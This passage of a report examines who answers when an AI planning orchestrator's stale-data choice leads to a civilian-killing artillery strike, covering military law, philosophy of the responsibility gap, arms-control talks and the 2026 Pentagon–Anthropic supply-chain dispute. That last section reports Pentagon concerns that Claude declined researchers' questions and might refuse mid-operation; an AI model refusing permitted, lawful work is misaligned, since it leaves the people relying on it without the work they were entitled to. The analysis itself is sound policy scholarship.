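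The directive's five principles are human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability, according to the summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. "Understanding" comes closest to traceability, and a project team could reasonably cite it to demand a full trajectory record, but none of the five expressly requires a log of each subtask and each source the system passed over. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a British military ethics site. Applying Part 1 has proved difficult enough that Cockburn and Farrow wrote a June 2026 report on the practical challenges, which is listed by the research aggregator PulseAugur.

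A ministry could close much of this gap through its contracts. The Pentagon's January strategy ordered officials to add standard wording to AI contracts within 180 days, allowing the military "any lawful use" of the products. Another standard clause could require suppliers to record every subtask, source and approval, give the record to the government, and keep old model versions available for inquiries.

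## Who answers when a delegated task causes harm?

A complete record can help an inquiry establish what happened, but it doesn't determine who must answer for it. People tend to confuse four ideas. People cause a harm if it wouldn't have happened without something they did or failed to do. They are legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay. They are answerable if a superior, a minister or a parliament can demand an explanation and discipline or dismiss them. Others can also blame them, fairly or unfairly, whether or not any of these applies.

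In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but charged nobody with a crime, because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

### A strike on the orchard

Suppose the river-crossing system again relies on the track database's 22:00 entry and reports at midnight that the tank company is still in the orchard. The tanks have left, and families fleeing the fighting have since stopped there. The system never opened the drone images from 23:40, which show the families' cars. The watch officer passes the answer to the commander, who orders artillery to fire at 00:30, and nine civilians die.

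| Who | What they probably knew | What they controlled | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch officer | The answer on the screen, but not the age of the position | The question, and whether to pass the answer on | Reasonable checks, and a warning about any doubts |
| Commander | That the target came from software | The order to fire, and the checks required before it | Feasible steps to verify the target |
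| System owner | That the database could be hours old | Which sources to connect, and what the screen shows | A visible warning about old data |
| Test authority | How often the system relied on old data in trials | The conditions attached to approval | A clear statement of what the trials did not cover |
| Contractor | How the orchestrator tends to choose sources | Tool descriptions, default settings and logs | Software that meets the contract, and disclosure of known faults |
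| Model developer | The model's general weaknesses, but not this headquarters' data | Training, documentation and terms of use | Accurate documentation, and whatever the contract adds |

All six helped cause the strike, so causation alone does little to show who should answer for it. The commander controlled the guns but didn't know how old the position data was. The contractor knew how the software chose its sources but didn't control the guns. The system owner, the office that runs the software for the headquarters, had both useful knowledge and some control, since it knew the database was stale and could have put the time of the last sighting on the screen. An inquiry that started with the person who gave the order might take a long time to reach that office.

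Small changes in the facts would change who has the most to explain. If the test authority had reported that the system often used old positions, and the system owner had filed the report without telling anyone, it would be the owner. If the report had reached the commander, it would be the commander.

The compulsory review in Sahoo's framework must reconstruct events from the logs, find the root cause and determine which institutions are accountable, from the developer to international bodies. In his drone scenario, the review identifies the enemy's false data as the root cause, recommends stricter certification for that class of agent, and updates the buyer's assumptions about spoofing. These changes are sensible, but nobody in the scenario has to explain a decision to a superior.

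The families would find it hard to sue the suppliers in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. The first condition would be hard to meet for an orchestrator, because no specification required it to prefer the track database at midnight. But some American courts have also barred claims against contractors that arise from combat, so a judge might dismiss the case without considering the specifications.

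### What a commander has to know

The commander has a direct duty to take precautions under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers judge compliance by the information reasonably available at the time, and in this case they would argue about the drone images, which the headquarters had. Half an hour passed between the answer and the order to fire, so if the commander could have seen the images by asking one question, it is hard to say that checking wasn't feasible. If only the orchestrator could search the image store, the commander has a stronger defence, but it becomes harder to defend whoever set up that arrangement.

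Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove that a military commander had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. The United States has not joined the court, but its own law has recognised the doctrine since the trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita after the Second World War.

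The knowledge requirement varies between treaties. The test in Additional Protocol I is whether commanders had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach. Under that wording, a commander who received no warning isn't guilty merely for failing to look for one. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter, so a commander who never asked may still be liable.

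Neither version of the doctrine applies to the orchard strike, because there was no crime for the commander to know about. The orchestrator chose the wrong database, but software can't commit a crime, and neither the officer nor the gunners meant to kill civilians. The doctrine would apply if the watch officer had seen the cars and forwarded the target anyway, and if the commander had ignored earlier reports of similar conduct.

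Repeated errors would change the commander's own legal position. If this were the third such strike in a month, and an analyst had reported after each of the first two that the system had used old positions, a commander who kept firing at its targets would know the risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The commander might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's law but not under the Rome Statute.

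A commander who can't correct an agent may still be able to disconnect it or order the artillery to ignore its targets, and could be held responsible for failing to do either. Sahoo's argument that command responsibility collapses when an agent formally accepts an order but doesn't change what it does is therefore too strong as a statement of law.

Armies apply a much wider rule. A commander answers to superiors for everything the unit does or fails to do, and can lose the post without having committed a crime. Under that rule, the commander answers for the orchard whichever database the software chose. But the rule can end the commander's career without leading anyone to fix the screen.

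### Whether machines leave a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can still predict what it will do. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that we can't assign to anyone under our usual ideas about responsibility.

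Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He asks whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer can't foresee the choices of a truly autonomous system, and may have warned the buyer about that. The officer can't control those choices, and the machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

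Both wrote long before language-model agents, but such agents make their argument easier to picture. Davidovic describes an agent that receives a speed of 45 miles an hour from a radar and 38 from a camera, and infers that both sensors are tracking the same vehicle. In older software, an engineer would have written a rule for that pair of sensors and could be asked to defend it. If the agent is wrong and there are two vehicles, no engineer wrote a rule that caused the mistake.

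The usual reply is that whoever decided to deploy the system, knowing it was unpredictable, is responsible for that decision. An officer who fires artillery near a village answers for that choice, even though nobody can say exactly where a shell will land. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, adds that armed forces already divide responsibility among levels of command, and that the same structure can cover a machine's creators and its military and civilian superiors.

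Who answers for the harm depends on what the people who deployed the system could have known. Suppose trials showed that the system relied on an outdated position in one answer out of 200, and the headquarters gets 360 answers a day. Anyone who had read the trial results could have predicted nearly two such errors a day, though nobody could have predicted the specific error at midnight. A commander who had that figure and allowed strikes based on the answers, without a check that the positions were current, can't claim that the harm at the orchard was unforeseeable.

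If the Pentagon fielded a new model on its 30-day schedule before anyone had measured it, the commander had no such figure to rely on. Fielding it unmeasured was still a decision, so responsibility moves up to the officials who set the schedule or waived the tests.

There is still the problem of many hands. The contractor wrote a slightly flattering description of the database, the test authority ran short of time, and the system owner wanted an uncluttered screen. Each choice was defensible, and each person's share of responsibility may be too small to justify punishment. The same problem occurs in hospitals and airlines without AI, so it isn't an objection specific to agents, although an orchestrator does involve more people.

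The gap is therefore most plausible for criminal punishment. It is much less plausible for answerability, because an organisation can assign that by order before anything goes wrong. For example, a headquarters could make one named officer answerable for every source connected to the system, and give that officer the power to disconnect any of them so that they are not blamed for sources they cannot control.

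### Blame and the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems. Its cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Elish found that accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' mistakes, although automation and design had limited what the operators could understand and do. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

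Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. But the watch officer at the river crossing is an obvious candidate for blame. The log contains the officer's name and the minute of approval, while the decision not to display the age of a position may be recorded only in the minutes of a design meeting two years earlier. A reviewer who had 20 seconds for each of the system's choices would look careless to a newspaper reader with much more time to consider them.

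Requiring human approval can make it harder to establish who is responsible, because it gives the organisation a person to blame even if that person had no realistic chance of catching the error. An inquiry is more likely to distinguish negligence from an impossible task if it can see exactly what was on the approving officer's screen. People can also shift blame onto the AI. For example, a commander who ignored two warnings might claim that the AI chose the target.

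### What the rules cover now

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the river-crossing system because it applies only to weapon systems. Software that cues or prioritises targets for an operator can fall under the directive if it is part of a weapon system. The directive might therefore apply to a ranking program installed in a missile launcher but not to the same program on a staff officer's laptop. The Pentagon last rewrote the directive in January 2023, and the White House ordered an update in 2026. That update would help the families at the orchard only if it covered software that makes recommendations as well as weapons.

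Congress has mostly asked for studies. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, it ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including agentic software, but didn't make that committee responsible for what any agent does.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Britain is bound by it. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Whether a planning assistant counts as a "means or method of warfare" is disputed. The case is fairly strong for an assistant that helps choose what to bomb and weak for one that books fuel, and the orchestrator at the river crossing does both. A single review before purchase would miss the map service added in May, so it would be sensible to repeat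 the review when the sources or the model change.

Britain's JSP 936 applies more broadly, covering the ministry's AI in general. Its responsibility principle requires the ministry to establish clearly which people are responsible for an AI-enabled system and how they exercise control throughout its life. Before the system entered service, a project team would therefore have to say who answers for the track database. But the directive is internal policy. It could support a disciplinary case against an official who ignored it, though it would not give the families in the orchard a claim in court.

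The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how the system is used, so it covers a private contractor's product as well as a ministry's own. If the headquarters lent its system to a civilian agency to plan evacuations, the Act could apply to that use. The developer of a general-purpose model also still has duties under the Act for the version it sells to civilians in Europe, which might give a ministry some useful documentation.

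### The UN talks

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their group of experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. The text is non-binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the United States had sought more flexibility in areas including human judgement.

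The draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. The river-crossing system doesn't meet this definition because it only makes recommendations. If someone connected it to armed drones and removed the approval gate, the combination would meet it. That would be true even if a commander had set the type of target at dusk, since the draft doesn't exempt a system merely because a person chose its parameters.

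Several of the draft's provisions would also be useful for planning software. States would review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identified or selected targets, take steps against automation bias, and prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person's involvement. They would also need internal procedures for investigating incidents. Under the draft, people and states stay accountable because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This means the orchestrator can't be held responsible, but the draft doesn't specify whether the commander or the contractor should be.

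States adopted a weaker text in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version drops references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An inquiry into the orchard would depend on traceability. The text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and the group's chair said it includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

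He was speaking at a preparatory meeting in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. Austria complained there that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which made them a majority, but the convention works by consensus.

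The review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the compromise a missed opportunity. Even a binding treaty along these lines would probably leave out software that only advises, so states would need another agreement, or their own laws, to cover the orchard case.

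### Who may limit what the software is for

Few rules cover planning software, so contracts set some of the limits, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who gets to write them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* traces the dispute to the Pentagon's wish to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations broke down, Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, a status that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of defence contracts.

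The Pentagon questioned whether it could rely on the software in a fight. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side, because voters can remove a government that sets bad limits on force but have no such power over a company.

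Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its contract terms and for speaking publicly about them. In its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties supported Anthropic. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the result four days before making his formal determination, and argued that suppliers would stop building safeguards if the department could exclude them over any safeguard it disliked.

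The Pentagon had used two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
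| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Pentagon could not, however, turn a disagreement over terms into a wider campaign against the company.

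The Washington court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different statute, FASCSA, and didn't say that the other judge had misread hers. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court found FASCSA broader, and found that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic couldn't touch the model after delivery. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy, and treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, and that the company had since resolved the refusals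 the court cited.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. It adds that the government could use the same reasoning against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with operations.

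Neither court had to decide who would answer for a bad strike, but whoever controls how a system is used ought to be responsible for that use. A ministry that insists on sole authority over every lawful use can't easily blame the supplier's terms when one of those uses goes wrong. A supplier that keeps a veto should expect questions if the veto leads to deaths at 05:40, and no parliament can dismiss its executives. Both sides were also arguing about the final stage of the process. A person approved the strike on the orchard, so no fully autonomous weapon was involved, and Anthropic's two restrictions would have allowed Claude to pick the track database.
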